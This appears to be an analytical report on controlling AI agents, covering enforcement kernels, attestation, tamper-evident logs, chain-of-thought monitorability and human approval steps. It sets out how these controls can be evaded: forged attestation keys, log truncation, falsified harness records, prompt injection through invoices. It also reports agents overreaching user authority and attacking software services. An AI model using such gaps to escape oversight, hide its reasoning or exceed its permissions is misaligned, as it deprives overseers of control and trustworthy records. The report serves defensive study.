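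This works because only a few facts about a payment matter. Other actions are harder to check. When a coding agent asks to write a file, the file may contain a bug fix or a program that leaks customer data, and no short rule can distinguish the two. AIGA's kernel must intercept every file change, so it could refuse the harmful one, but it has no rule for recognising it. The company could restrict where the agent may write files and what the resulting programs can connect to, which limits the damage without anyone having to judge the code.

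### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

In June 2026, Dobrin and Chmiel published the most detailed test so far of a kernel set against a system that tries to get past it. They work for ARYA Labs, the company that makes the kernel, and they built the adversary as well. They argue that a control has to have four properties:

- **Process separation.** The control runs as a separate program, and the agent cannot write to its code, settings or stored data.
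- **Enforcement on the only path.** Every consequential action goes through the control before it takes effect, because the deployment offers no other route.
- **Failing closed.** If the control is missing or broken, individual actions stop, and so eventually does the agent.
- **Outside evidence.** Each permitted action leaves a signed record that outsiders can verify, partly signed with a key that the control itself doesn't hold.

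The first two correspond closely to Anderson's demands that the monitor be tamper-proof and always invoked. The other two cover what happens when the monitor breaks and how anyone would know if it had been corrupted, which Anderson's conditions leave open. The list omits Anderson's third condition, that the monitor be small enough to analyse completely, but the paper approaches it by proving selected parts.

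#### What the proofs cover

Both proofs are about failing closed. The first uses Z3, a program that checks logical formulas, on a simplified model of the system. It shows that if the system is set to fail closed and lets an action pass, then the kernel returned "allow" and no communication error occurred. The second uses Kani, a tool that checks Rust programs, on part of the code that actually runs.

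That code is a circuit breaker, which controls whether requests keep going to a kernel that has been failing. It has three states. It lets requests through in normal operation, blocks them for a cooling-off period after repeated failures, and then lets one trial request through to check whether the kernel has recovered. The function also takes two true-or-false inputs, whether the cooling-off period is over and whether a trial request is already under way, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible cases.

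Dobrin and Chmiel also run an ordinary test that covers all twelve possible inputs. "Machine-checked for every possible input" is accurate, but with so few inputs, a person could check the function by hand. The proof is still useful because the running system calls this same function, so the verified code can't differ from the code in use. The proof doesn't show whether the kernel's rules are right. Dobrin and Chmiel say they have tested, but not proved, the code that signs and verifies permissions, the log's internal logic and the evaluation of policies. A mistake in any of those could let a bad payment through even if the circuit breaker worked perfectly.

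#### What the attacks covered

For the main experiment, the company built an exact replica of a system it uses in production and put the kernel in charge of it. The system proposes and applies changes to its own components. An adversary designed to escape drove the replica to attempt 1,000 changes to itself. The kernel refused all 704 that targeted the protected core, which includes the policy, the kernel and the list of permitted connections. It permitted the other 296, which were harmless.

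The next test was run with the operator's kill switch on, which sets the system's permitted autonomy to zero. The adversary attempted another 300 changes, 91 of them harmless, and the kernel refused every one. Refusing the harmless changes matters because a kill switch should block all changes, not just suspicious ones.

A separate set of 6,240 authorisation trials used forged, replayed and misdirected permissions. In 6,038 of them, the attack went over the network to the finished kernel, and the rest tested the decision logic in simpler settings. No attack succeeded. The kernel accepted a genuine order from the operator, so it wasn't refusing everything, and it refused the same order when the kill switch was on.

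None of the 704 attempts succeeded, but they were not independent draws from all the attacks an agent might make. If they had been, the result would put the success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. A fixed check that rejects one forged signature will reject the next three thousand for the same reason, so the large totals add less evidence than they seem to. The
variety of attacks matters more, and the trials that ran inside a single process covered eight types. Dobrin and Chmiel accept that the result covers only the attacks they tried and does not prove that all others would fail.

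The threat model also excluded an adversary who could read the operator's signing key or alter the environment of the service that stores the policies. A real attacker would target both. No outside team has yet tried to break the kernel, and the experiment covered one self-modifying system in one application. It tested only the kernel's decisions, not whether the changes the kernel permitted lasted. The results are good evidence that the kernel works as designed, but weaker evidence that it would withstand a capable language model with weeks to look for a way around it.

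The kernel may be too slow for some uses. With 20 requests at a time, the slowest 1% took about half a second or longer, although the kernel met a 10-millisecond limit on the company's production machine. A half-second delay wouldn't matter when processing an invoice, but it is five times the 100-millisecond limit for answers to AIGA's T3 agents.

#### The comparison with other products

Dobrin and Chmiel compare their kernel with three systems that also offer to control agents:

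| System | Where it decides | What has to call it |
|---|---|---|
| Galileo Agent Control | Inside the agent's own process | Hooks that developers place in the agent's code |
| Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit | Inside the agent's own process | The software framework the agent runs on |
| Microsoft Authorization Fabric, a published design | In a separate service | The agent's runtime, or a process beside it |
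| Unfireable Safety Kernel | In a separate process | Checkpoints on the route to the action |

They object that in the three other systems, the agent's side decides whether to call the check. If a developer forgets a hook, or the agent finds a tool without one, the action goes ahead unchecked. The objection is sound, and it applies even to the Authorization Fabric, which makes its decisions in a separate service.

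However, the contrast is less sharp than the paper suggests. An agent can bypass the Unfireable Safety Kernel unless the operator has closed every other path. The product helps with this, because a deployment missing any of its four checkpoints fails to build, and a background program looks for actions that skipped one. But if somebody leaves a saved password for the bank's website on the machine, the build check will not find it. The product also includes a Python library that runs inside the agent's process and reports events to the kernel. Process separation was supposed to make it unnecessary to depend on code running there.

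The paper describes Galileo's and Microsoft's tools as complementary to a kernel. The tools are better at expressing detailed policies, and a kernel could apply those policies at a point the agent can't avoid. This seems right, but combining them would make the trusted part of the system larger, so somebody would have to check more code.

### Changing a kernel that the agent cannot change

"Non-modifiable" can mean that the agent cannot change the kernel or that nobody can change it. Only the first meaning makes sense, for AIGA's kernel or any other. If nobody could fix the kernel, its first serious flaw would stay open for as long as the agent ran, and anyone who learned of the flaw could exploit it repeatedly.

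Dobrin and Chmiel use the first meaning. Their kernel has no command for adding new kinds of requests while it runs, so the operator has to rebuild and reinstall the program to add one. The operator also signs a list of approved releases with a key that the kernel doesn't hold, and a background program raises an alert if the running version doesn't match the list.

Patching a flawed kernel would go roughly like this:

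1. Engineers fix the flaw and build a new version from source code that others can inspect.
2. They send the same requests to the old and new versions and compare the answers. Only the answers that the fix was meant to change should differ.
3. The operator signs the new version's hash.
4. The bank, or anyone else who relies on attestation, adds the new hash to the ones it accepts.
5. The operator installs the new version. If the kernel fails closed, the agent can't make payments during the switch.
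6. The bank stops accepting the old hash.

The last step is easy to forget. The old version still has a valid signature, so until outsiders reject it, an attacker could reinstall it and bring the flaw back. But if the bank drops the old hash too early, it will refuse payments from every company that hasn't updated yet.

The comparison in step 2 is hard to get right, even for a careful team that is trying to change nothing. When Dobrin and Chmiel moved their kernel from Python to Rust, they sent 1,000 generated requests to both versions and got byte-identical answers, apart from a few fields such as timestamps. Both versions also rejected all 17 types of attack in the same way. After the new kernel went into service, a daily comparison against the live system found nine differences that the routine checks on code changes had missed, including some in the kernel's decisions.

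Rules need their own protection because they change much more often than code does. The Unfireable Safety Kernel keeps some of its policies in a separate service that can accept changes while the kernel runs. If a list of patterns in that service is empty, everything on that path is allowed, so clearing a list is a privileged operation. A company could have a kernel whose code matches its approved hash exactly and still lose a lot of money because somebody raised the payment limit to $10 million. Attestation would reveal that change only if it covered the rules as well as the kernel's code.

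Whoever holds the operator's key can change what the agent is allowed to do. Dobrin and Chmiel say that their design can't stop an operator from signing a malicious policy, though outsiders could detect it afterwards. They plan to require several people's signatures. Until then, the claim that the agent cannot modify the kernel holds only if the agent never obtains the one key or persuades the person who has it. For the same reason, letting the agent propose the kernel's updates, as AIGA does, seems unwise.

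### What a full proof costs

The best-known attempt to verify a whole kernel is the proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel that separates programs from one another. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its C code does exactly what its specification describes. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof ran to about 200,000 lines. Building the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, including the development of new tools and methods. At $200,000 per person-year, the proof would cost about $4 million.

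Patching a verified kernel requires additional proof work. Small local changes took little work to reverify, but one larger feature that touched many parts of the kernel took one and a half to two person-years. A company therefore has to choose between fixing a flaw now and having a proof that covers the fix. Most would install the patch first, and they would probably be right to. A mandate requiring a complete proof before every update could leave known flaws unfixed for months.

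These figures are from 2009, and AI is likely to reduce them greatly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means putting it into a form a computer can check. Formalising mathematics is different work from verifying an operating system, but the proofs are checked in much the same way. As Tegmark and Omohundro argue, it doesn't matter that an AI wrote a proof if a small trusted program checks it.

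Even if proofs took less work, people would still have to decide what to prove. The specification for seL4 describes how a kernel should manage memory and pass messages between programs. A specification for the invoice agent's kernel would have to correctly define a payment, an approved supplier and a valid token. If its writers forgot about changed bank details, the proof would still succeed, and the kernel would allow the payment to the fraudster.

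### The hardware underneath

Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware, the C compiler and a small amount of other code worked correctly. An attested kernel also relies on its hardware to identify the running code, because the bank learns which code is running only from a signature made by the processor. Researchers have defeated the protections of commercial trusted execution environments (TEEs), in some cases obtaining the keys that sign attestation evidence.

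Someone with such a key could sign a statement that a machine is running the approved kernel when it has no kernel at all. The hash would match, the signature would verify and the bank would accept the payment. Attestation is good evidence only while the processor maker's keys stay secret, and anyone who relies on it needs a way to stop trusting a processor once a flaw becomes known. AIGA makes this forgery harder at its upper tiers by requiring two kinds of TEE, but a T2 agent like the one paying invoices needs only one.

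An agent that can run only ordinary software on a rented server would usually find it hard to extract a key from the processor. The machine's owner has a much better chance, with physical access and plenty of time. Attestation is therefore more useful to a company that wants to know its kernel is intact than to a regulator dealing with a company that does not want to run one.

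## What a log that cannot be switched off proves

The kernel that checks the invoice agent's payments also logs them, and AIGA forbids turning that log off. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among the claims operators commonly make. That means no action is missing and nobody altered the entries. Readers often also assume that the reasons an agent gave for its actions are true. Each of these three claims needs different evidence, and the usual technique, the hash chain, supports only the claim that nobody altered the entries.

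### Three entries in a chain

If H is the function that computes a hash, each entry's hash in a chain also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). Here are three entries from the invoice agent's log, with invented and shortened hashes:

| i | Entry | h(i) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, paid a paper supplier $800, under the limit | 4f1c |
| 2 | 09:10, paid a tool supplier $4,800, approved by the finance manager | a973 |
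| 3 | 09:25, refused a $2,000 payment in cryptocurrency | 08be |

An auditor recomputes each hash from the start and compares it with the stored one. If a forger changes $4,800 to $480, entry 2 gives a different hash, say 61d0. The forger can overwrite a973 with 61d0, but the kernel computed entry 3's hash, 08be, from a973, so entry 3 no longer matches. Every later entry also fails unless the forger recomputes every hash from entry 2 onwards.

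Anyone who can write to the whole file can do that, so AIGA's kernel also signs each entry, which means a forger needs the kernel's key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test of a chain protected by a secret key, in which the check detected all 500 attempts to change, remove, reorder or forge entries in ten-entry logs.

None of those attempts cut entries off the end, where a chain is weakest. If somebody deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still have correct hashes and valid signatures. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for biological designs, notes that every beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain. Aylward's check for missing sequence numbers doesn't help, because the sequence 1, 2 has no gap. The auditor can notice the loss only if someone else has stored the latest hash, 08be, or knows that there should be three entries.

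A log can also lose its latest entries without an attacker. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a product that rules on agents' requests and logs each decision. In one deliberately weakened setup, the database confirmed each entry before saving it to disk. Crashes in five runs destroyed the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, and every chain still passed verification.

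### Merkle roots and the hour between them

AIGA's regional hubs store evidence of their logs with one another by exchanging Merkle roots. To make one, a program hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash is left. For four entries:

root = H( H(H(e₁), H(e₂)), H(H(e₃), H(e₄)) )

A change to any entry changes the root. To prove that e₂ is in the log, the company needs to supply only H(e₁) and the combined hash of e₃ and e₄. Even with a million entries, a proof takes about 20 hashes and none of the other entries, so the company could show the bank one approval without revealing its other suppliers' bills.

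Until the next hourly exchange, anyone who controls a hub can rewrite the current hour's entries and publish a root that matches the false version. If the invoice agent makes 40 payments an hour, up to 40 entries are exposed, about 20 on average. Shaw's system could sustain 58.5 decisions a second for one customer. At that rate, up to 210,600 entries would be exposed.

Entries can also be tampered with before they reach the hub. Aylward gives no figure for how often agents must upload them. If agents uploaded entries every five minutes, someone with access to an agent's log file would have up to five minutes to delete the latest ones unnoticed. Someone who controlled both the file and the hub would have up to 65 minutes.

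An hour seems needlessly long. With the shorter of the two hash functions Aylward allows, a root takes 48 bytes. A hub that published one every minute would send about 69 kilobytes a day and cut its own part of the exposure to one minute.

### Whether every action is in the log

Suppose the invoice agent makes two approved payments in March, A and B. The kernel's log contains only A and B, even if the agent also makes payment C, which nobody approved, by logging in to the bank's website with a saved password. Examining the log therefore cannot reveal whether the agent made payment C.

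Zhao proves this formally. If an agent could take a forbidden action without changing any independent record, no sound test can confirm that every action followed the rules. Signatures, chains and outside copies of the hashes don't help, because the log never recorded C.

The remedy is a second record, kept by a party that neither the agent nor its operator controls. For payments, this can be the bank statement. A payment on the statement but not in the log bypassed the kernel, and one in the log but not on the statement probably never went through. One unapproved payment disproves the claim that a person approved every payment, but to support the claim, the auditor needs a record in which every payment must appear and an approval for each one. File changes on the company's own computers are harder to audit because outsiders don't normally record them.

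In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy on agent harnesses, the software that runs a model's tools and usually writes its records. They made one harness falsify its record in 28 runs. In half of the runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it invented a sentence. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. They found every falsehood by comparing the records with a ledger kept outside the harness.

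A later test, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented or rewritten text raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. A record can also be incomplete without tampering. In 19 of 28 ordinary runs, one widely used harness left out tool calls that the model had requested. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

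An enforcement kernel improves on this because it writes the log separately from the agent, but the company runs both. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log kept within the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator. The kernel's log may satisfy a company that is worried about its agent, but a regulator that is worried about the company would also want the bank's statement.

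The rule that logging cannot stop also needs interpreting, because any log stops when its disk is full. A designer can instead make the agent stop when the log does. Shaw's product saves each decision before sending it, and sends nothing if the save fails. Shaw injected 13 kinds of fault in 70 runs, including crashes and full storage, and found no delivered decision missing from the log among about 156,000 requests.

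On one laptop at low load, this protection took about 45% of the server's time per decision. It also depends on the operator choosing the strict mode. Otherwise, the product lets an agent act during an outage and leaves a marker that it acted without a decision.

Even a complete log of decisions doesn't prove that the approved actions took place, so an entry marked "allowed" doesn't mean that a payment was made. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests appeared in the log although the client never got an answer, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the client's deadline.

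### Whether the stated reasons are true

Attestation can show only where a report of the agent's reasoning came from, although Aylward calls it "hardware-level proof" that the report is honest. Suppose the invoice agent reports that it paid a new account because the supplier had changed banks. Attestation does not compare that explanation with the computation that led to the payment. Using two makers' hardware, as AIGA requires, only adds a second signature to the same explanation.

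Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that signed evidence in general has the same limit. A valid signature shows that a source vouched for a fact, but the fact may still be false. The honesty of the explanation depends on the model, and researchers have tried to measure it.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which this text can mislead. The model may settle on an answer and then compose a justification. It may need the extra text to work out the answer, even though the words don't show how it did so. Or it may hide information in its choice of words.

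In a common test, a model gets the same question with and without a hint, such as an answer suggested by the user. If the hint changes the model's answer, the tester checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 openly available models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The paper also cites earlier results of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates are rough, since three ways of grading the same answers gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

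These rates give a rough sense of how much an agent's report can prove. Suppose an investigator sees a 10% chance that hidden text in an invoice steered a payment, and the agent's report doesn't mention any such influence. Suppose also that the model never reports an influence that wasn't there. If it always discloses real ones, the chance falls to zero. If it discloses them 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. At 40% it falls only to about 6%, and at 25% to about 8%. Attestation doesn't change these numbers, but it does rule out the possibility that the operator swapped in a more flattering report, which is useful but a much smaller claim than Aylward's.

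The evidence from newer models is mixed. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models, while OpenAI disclosed a substantial drop in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that this kind of monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found from AISI's tests of unreleased models that many properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

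However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task, and *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites an evaluation that rated most current frontier models as fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Logging the reasoning is therefore still worthwhile. An investigator has an excellent lead if the agent wrote that it had found an instruction in an invoice to use a new account, but learns little if the log contains nothing like that.

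The operator may not be able to log the original reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and one of Anthropic's settings returns just a signature. In Young's keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did, so a log that kept only the agent's final explanation would miss most of these mentions.

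### Storage, privacy and people to read it

Storage is the smallest of the burdens. Dai and colleagues' outside ledger took up 2.78 times the space of the records it checked, and they put the minimum at 1.08 times. At the higher ratio, an agent that writes 10 megabytes of records a day would need about 14 gigabytes a year for the records and the ledger together. A thousand such agents would fill one large hard drive a year.

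The invoice agent's log contains personal data, including names and bank details, that the company may later have to erase, but deleting an entry breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) avoids this by chaining only the decision and a fingerprint of each request, and storing the encrypted details separately. The operator can then destroy the details and add an entry recording the erasure without breaking the chain.

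However, a fingerprint can reveal short or predictable data. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can quickly hash them all and look for a match. Adding a random secret to each fingerprint, and erasing the secret along with the details, would prevent this. Erasure also destroys evidence. Sato recommends keeping session records for at least 12 months, but a company may discover fraud after that.

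Trade secrets limit who may read a log. Davies and Bearman explain that rivals could train their own models on a model's raw reasoning, so Davies and Bearman would restrict access to qualified outsiders such as governments and accredited researchers. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes encrypting every entry so that the operator can reveal one event at a time. That would help in a dispute over a single payment, but an auditor looking for a pattern would need to see many events.

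Someone then has to read the whole log, and at two minutes an entry, a thousand entries a day would take one person 33 hours. Reading isn't very reliable either. When Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records, panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the untouched ones. One AI reader flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the untouched ones. Automatic comparison with a second record did much better, so companies should probably pay for that before hiring more readers.

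AI readers can struggle even when given the right answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of three AI judges to grade a model's analyses of possible security flaws. The judges saw the code, the model's reasoning and the correct answer. They gave the right grade 42% of the time, whereas always choosing the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time.

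### Before and after the damage

A log helps to stop an agent only if something reads it in time. The kernel can read it, for example to add up the day's payments to a supplier before allowing another. A monitoring program can also read entries as they arrive and alert the person with the kill switch. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI has said its monitoring of models' reasoning would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but the monitoring wasn't running at the time. Once someone decides to stop an agent, they can also use the log to find the other agents that agent has given work to and the payments still in progress.

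Comparison with outside records usually comes later. If the bank's statement arrives each morning, the company may learn of payment C almost a day after the money left. The delay can also last months. *Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) mentions an attack in May by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems, which independent researchers discovered only months later. By then a log can't prevent the attack, but it can help investigators establish what the agents did and which systems need repair.

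For liability, a log can settle whether an action broke a stated rule. In Zhao's invented example, a firm's policy requires a person to approve each outgoing attachment through a separate authorisation server. The agent's chat window recorded a user's confirmation for one email, but the server had no matching approval, so the email broke the policy. The records still don't show what the user understood when confirming it, or who is legally responsible.

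If the server had lost its log for that hour, the auditor could not have decided either way. An operator facing a large claim might be better off with a lost log than with a damning one. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. It seems fairest for the operator to bear it, since the operator chose where to store the log and could have paid someone else to keep a copy.

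## Whether human approval steps catch bad actions

An approval step relies on a person to notice things that no rule covers, such as a supplier having closed in March. For the step to work, the person needs the right information, enough time to read it and a real chance to refuse.

### What a sound approval step contains

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, designs an approval step for agents that manage an organisation's servers. A gateway, which does the job of an enforcement kernel, suspends the agent's call before it takes effect. A human reviewer then sees who asked for the action, the reason, the exact arguments and a preview from a trial run that changes nothing. Approval covers only a hash of that tool and those arguments, and it expires.

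For the invoice agent, the finance manager might see a payment of $4,800, the full account number, the purchase order, and a note that the account number changed last week. If the manager approves, the kernel stores a hash of the instruction and computes it again just before sending the payment. If the agent has swapped the account number, the hashes differ and the kernel blocks the payment. If the approval expires after 15 minutes, the agent can't save it for next month. If the manager never answers, the kernel should reject the payment.

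The hash and the expiry don't stop the agent from repeating a payment. Two identical payments have the same hash, so the agent could pay the $4,800 twice within the 15 minutes. Podala Narasimha's stated aim is to stop an agent from reusing an approval for a different action, which doesn't cover repeating the same one. The kernel can prevent this by giving each request its own number and cancelling the approval after one use.

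Podala Narasimha also bases the need for approval on the type of action and the environment. Engineers build software in a development environment, test it in staging, and run it for customers in production.

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, such as reading a log | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose, such as drafting a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic; a person reviews the draft |
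| Act, such as restarting a service | Automatic | Notify a person | Approval |
| Destroy, such as deleting a service | Approval | Approval | Refused |

In production, the agent can't ask to delete anything, so a tired reviewer can't approve a deletion. Reviewers are also under less pressure with the "propose" row, because they can read drafts when it suits them. For example, the invoice agent could draft payments all day, and the manager could release them together at five o'clock.

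### The reviewers' workload

Suppose a company's agents submit 200 actions an hour for human approval and a careful review takes 90 seconds. The reviews would take five hours of work every hour. Five reviewers would have to work without a break, and they could never clear the backlog from any burst of requests. Seven reviewers would be more realistic.

If one action in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers catch 80% of the harmful ones, they read 1,250 actions for each one they catch, which takes about 31 hours. One harmful action gets through for every 5,000 reviewed, or about one a day if the agent takes 200 actions an hour around the clock.

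Each reviewer checks 40 actions an hour, or 320 in an eight-hour shift, and sees a harmful one about every three shifts. It is hard to stay alert for something that rare, and the assumption that reviewers catch 80% of harmful actions is generous.

### How people review in practice

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they do think when a decision seems to matter.

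For a better test, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The block rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewers in the example above would read about 7,350 actions for each bad action they caught at a 13.6% block rate, and 20,000 at 5%.

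The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the people who clicked through fastest from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Anthropic was also comparing people with an automatic check that it wanted to make the default. Even with these caveats, the catch rate would have to be several times higher for approval to look like a strong control.

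People judge approval requests better when the screen helps them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an external auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks fine on its own because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

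| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

In the last version, the screen showed the user's original restriction next to a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Only 20 people used each version, so the gain over the full log could be due to chance, but the gain over the short description is much larger. People who saw only the exact arguments, which many designs treat as the main safeguard, still approved 43% of the unsafe requests.

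These volunteers knew their job was to review, and half the requests were bad. A company's reviewers see bad requests far less often, so their catch rate could be closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

The off-switch game gives a rough estimate of the value of such reviewers. For the game's least confident agent, deferring is worth about 3.2 if the reviewers see the best of the four screens and about 1.1 if they see the short description. Deferring to Anthropic's testers is worth at most −0.9, assuming they never refuse a good action. That is better than acting without asking, which is worth −2, but worse than doing nothing.

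People without a software background had similar trouble. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 of them supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, taking about eight seconds per decision. Some approvals were reasonable; 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which a real traveller might well have welcomed. But 35% let it read private messages.

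Another group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. The group blocked only about 40% of the overreach overall, yet its members felt as much in control as the other participants. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 people, participants also often didn't notice their own lapses in overseeing agents.

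Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Hossain and colleagues draw on a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found the bias in experts and novices, and in teams and individuals. Telling reviewers to concentrate is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent it.

Many users eventually stop reviewing individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each action to monitoring the agent, and that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without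 necessarily improving safety.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) partly supports this. The 17 developers interviewed also set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and checked the results. But interruptions are weak evidence of safety monitoring. People most often interrupted an agent to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Interrupting an agent also doesn't reverse a bank transfer it has already sent.

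Automatic approval is also common in reported incidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action.

### Holding only irreversible actions

The simplest way to cut reviewers' workload is to ask them about fewer actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. If the same share of the 200 actions an hour were irreversible, and people reviewed only those, they would see one or two an hour and could spend ten minutes on each. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a version that also considers the possible damage. In that version, fixed rules refuse the most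 dangerous actions and allow the safe ones, and a person decides the rest.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions misses harm that starts with a reversible step. An agent that handles invoices can easily undo a change to a supplier's bank details, but only until the next payment goes to the new account. Reading a confidential bid changes nothing on the computer, but once the agent's provider or a later recipient has seen the bid, nobody can undo the disclosure.

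The company also has to know in advance what an action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a "clean" command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because a file in each project defines what the command does. Anyone who reads only the command would put both actions in the same category.

Wu and colleagues built a system that runs each command in an isolated container and reports the effects to an AI approver. If the approver refuses, the system restores the earlier state. Harm occurred in 6.7% of 682 coding tasks, compared with at least 14.8% under each of six existing systems. The method depends on keeping every effect inside the container, so it can preview a bank transfer but can't undo a real one.

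### Asking two people

If two reviewers each catch 80% of harmful actions, and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 96%. At 200 actions an hour, one harmful action would get through about every five days instead of every day, but the company would need ten people instead of five, all reading without a break.

The two reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, because both see the same screen and neither may know that the supplier has closed. If half of the harmful actions that one reviewer misses are impossible for anyone to spot from that screen, the pair catches about 89% of harmful actions, and a third reviewer would add only about one percentage point. Each reviewer may also check less carefully because the other is checking, and Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about teams gives some reason to expect that.

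Requiring two people to approve each action also blocks more legitimate actions. If each person wrongly refuses 14%, as the volunteers with the best screen did, and their errors are independent, about 26% of legitimate actions are blocked. Anthropic, Hossain and colleagues, and Yan all tested people who decided alone, so their experiments don't show how much a second reviewer adds.

The strongest case for requiring two people to approve an action is that a fraudster who bribes or deceives one manager still has to get past the other. The rule is sensible for a few very large payments, but it is a poor way to work through a long queue. The EU's AI Act already requires two people to verify biometric matches.

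### Letting an AI screen first

Anthropic's automatic check did far better than the company's testers on the commands the testers saw, blocking 937 of 1,053. The testers blocked only six of the 116 that it missed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The check does less well on subtler cases. In an earlier Anthropic test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions where the agent went beyond what the user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user.

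At those rates, about one action an hour from the company's queue would go to a person, and about one in six of these would be harmful. The reviewer would read about seven actions for each harmful one caught, instead of 1,250. But if the reviewer still caught only 80% of the harmful actions they saw, the two stages together would stop about 66% of all harmful actions, which is worse than having five careful people read everything. Making the AI's refusals final would stop 83%, but it would also block about four legitimate actions in every 1,000.

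Yan's experiment shows that the second stage, human review, can be the weak one. An AI screened the assistant's actions and referred all seven cases of overreach to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

An independent test found much higher miss rates. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three widely used coding agents with automatic approval. The checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that fell outside the user's authority. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, meaning only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well, and the checker approved the deletion.

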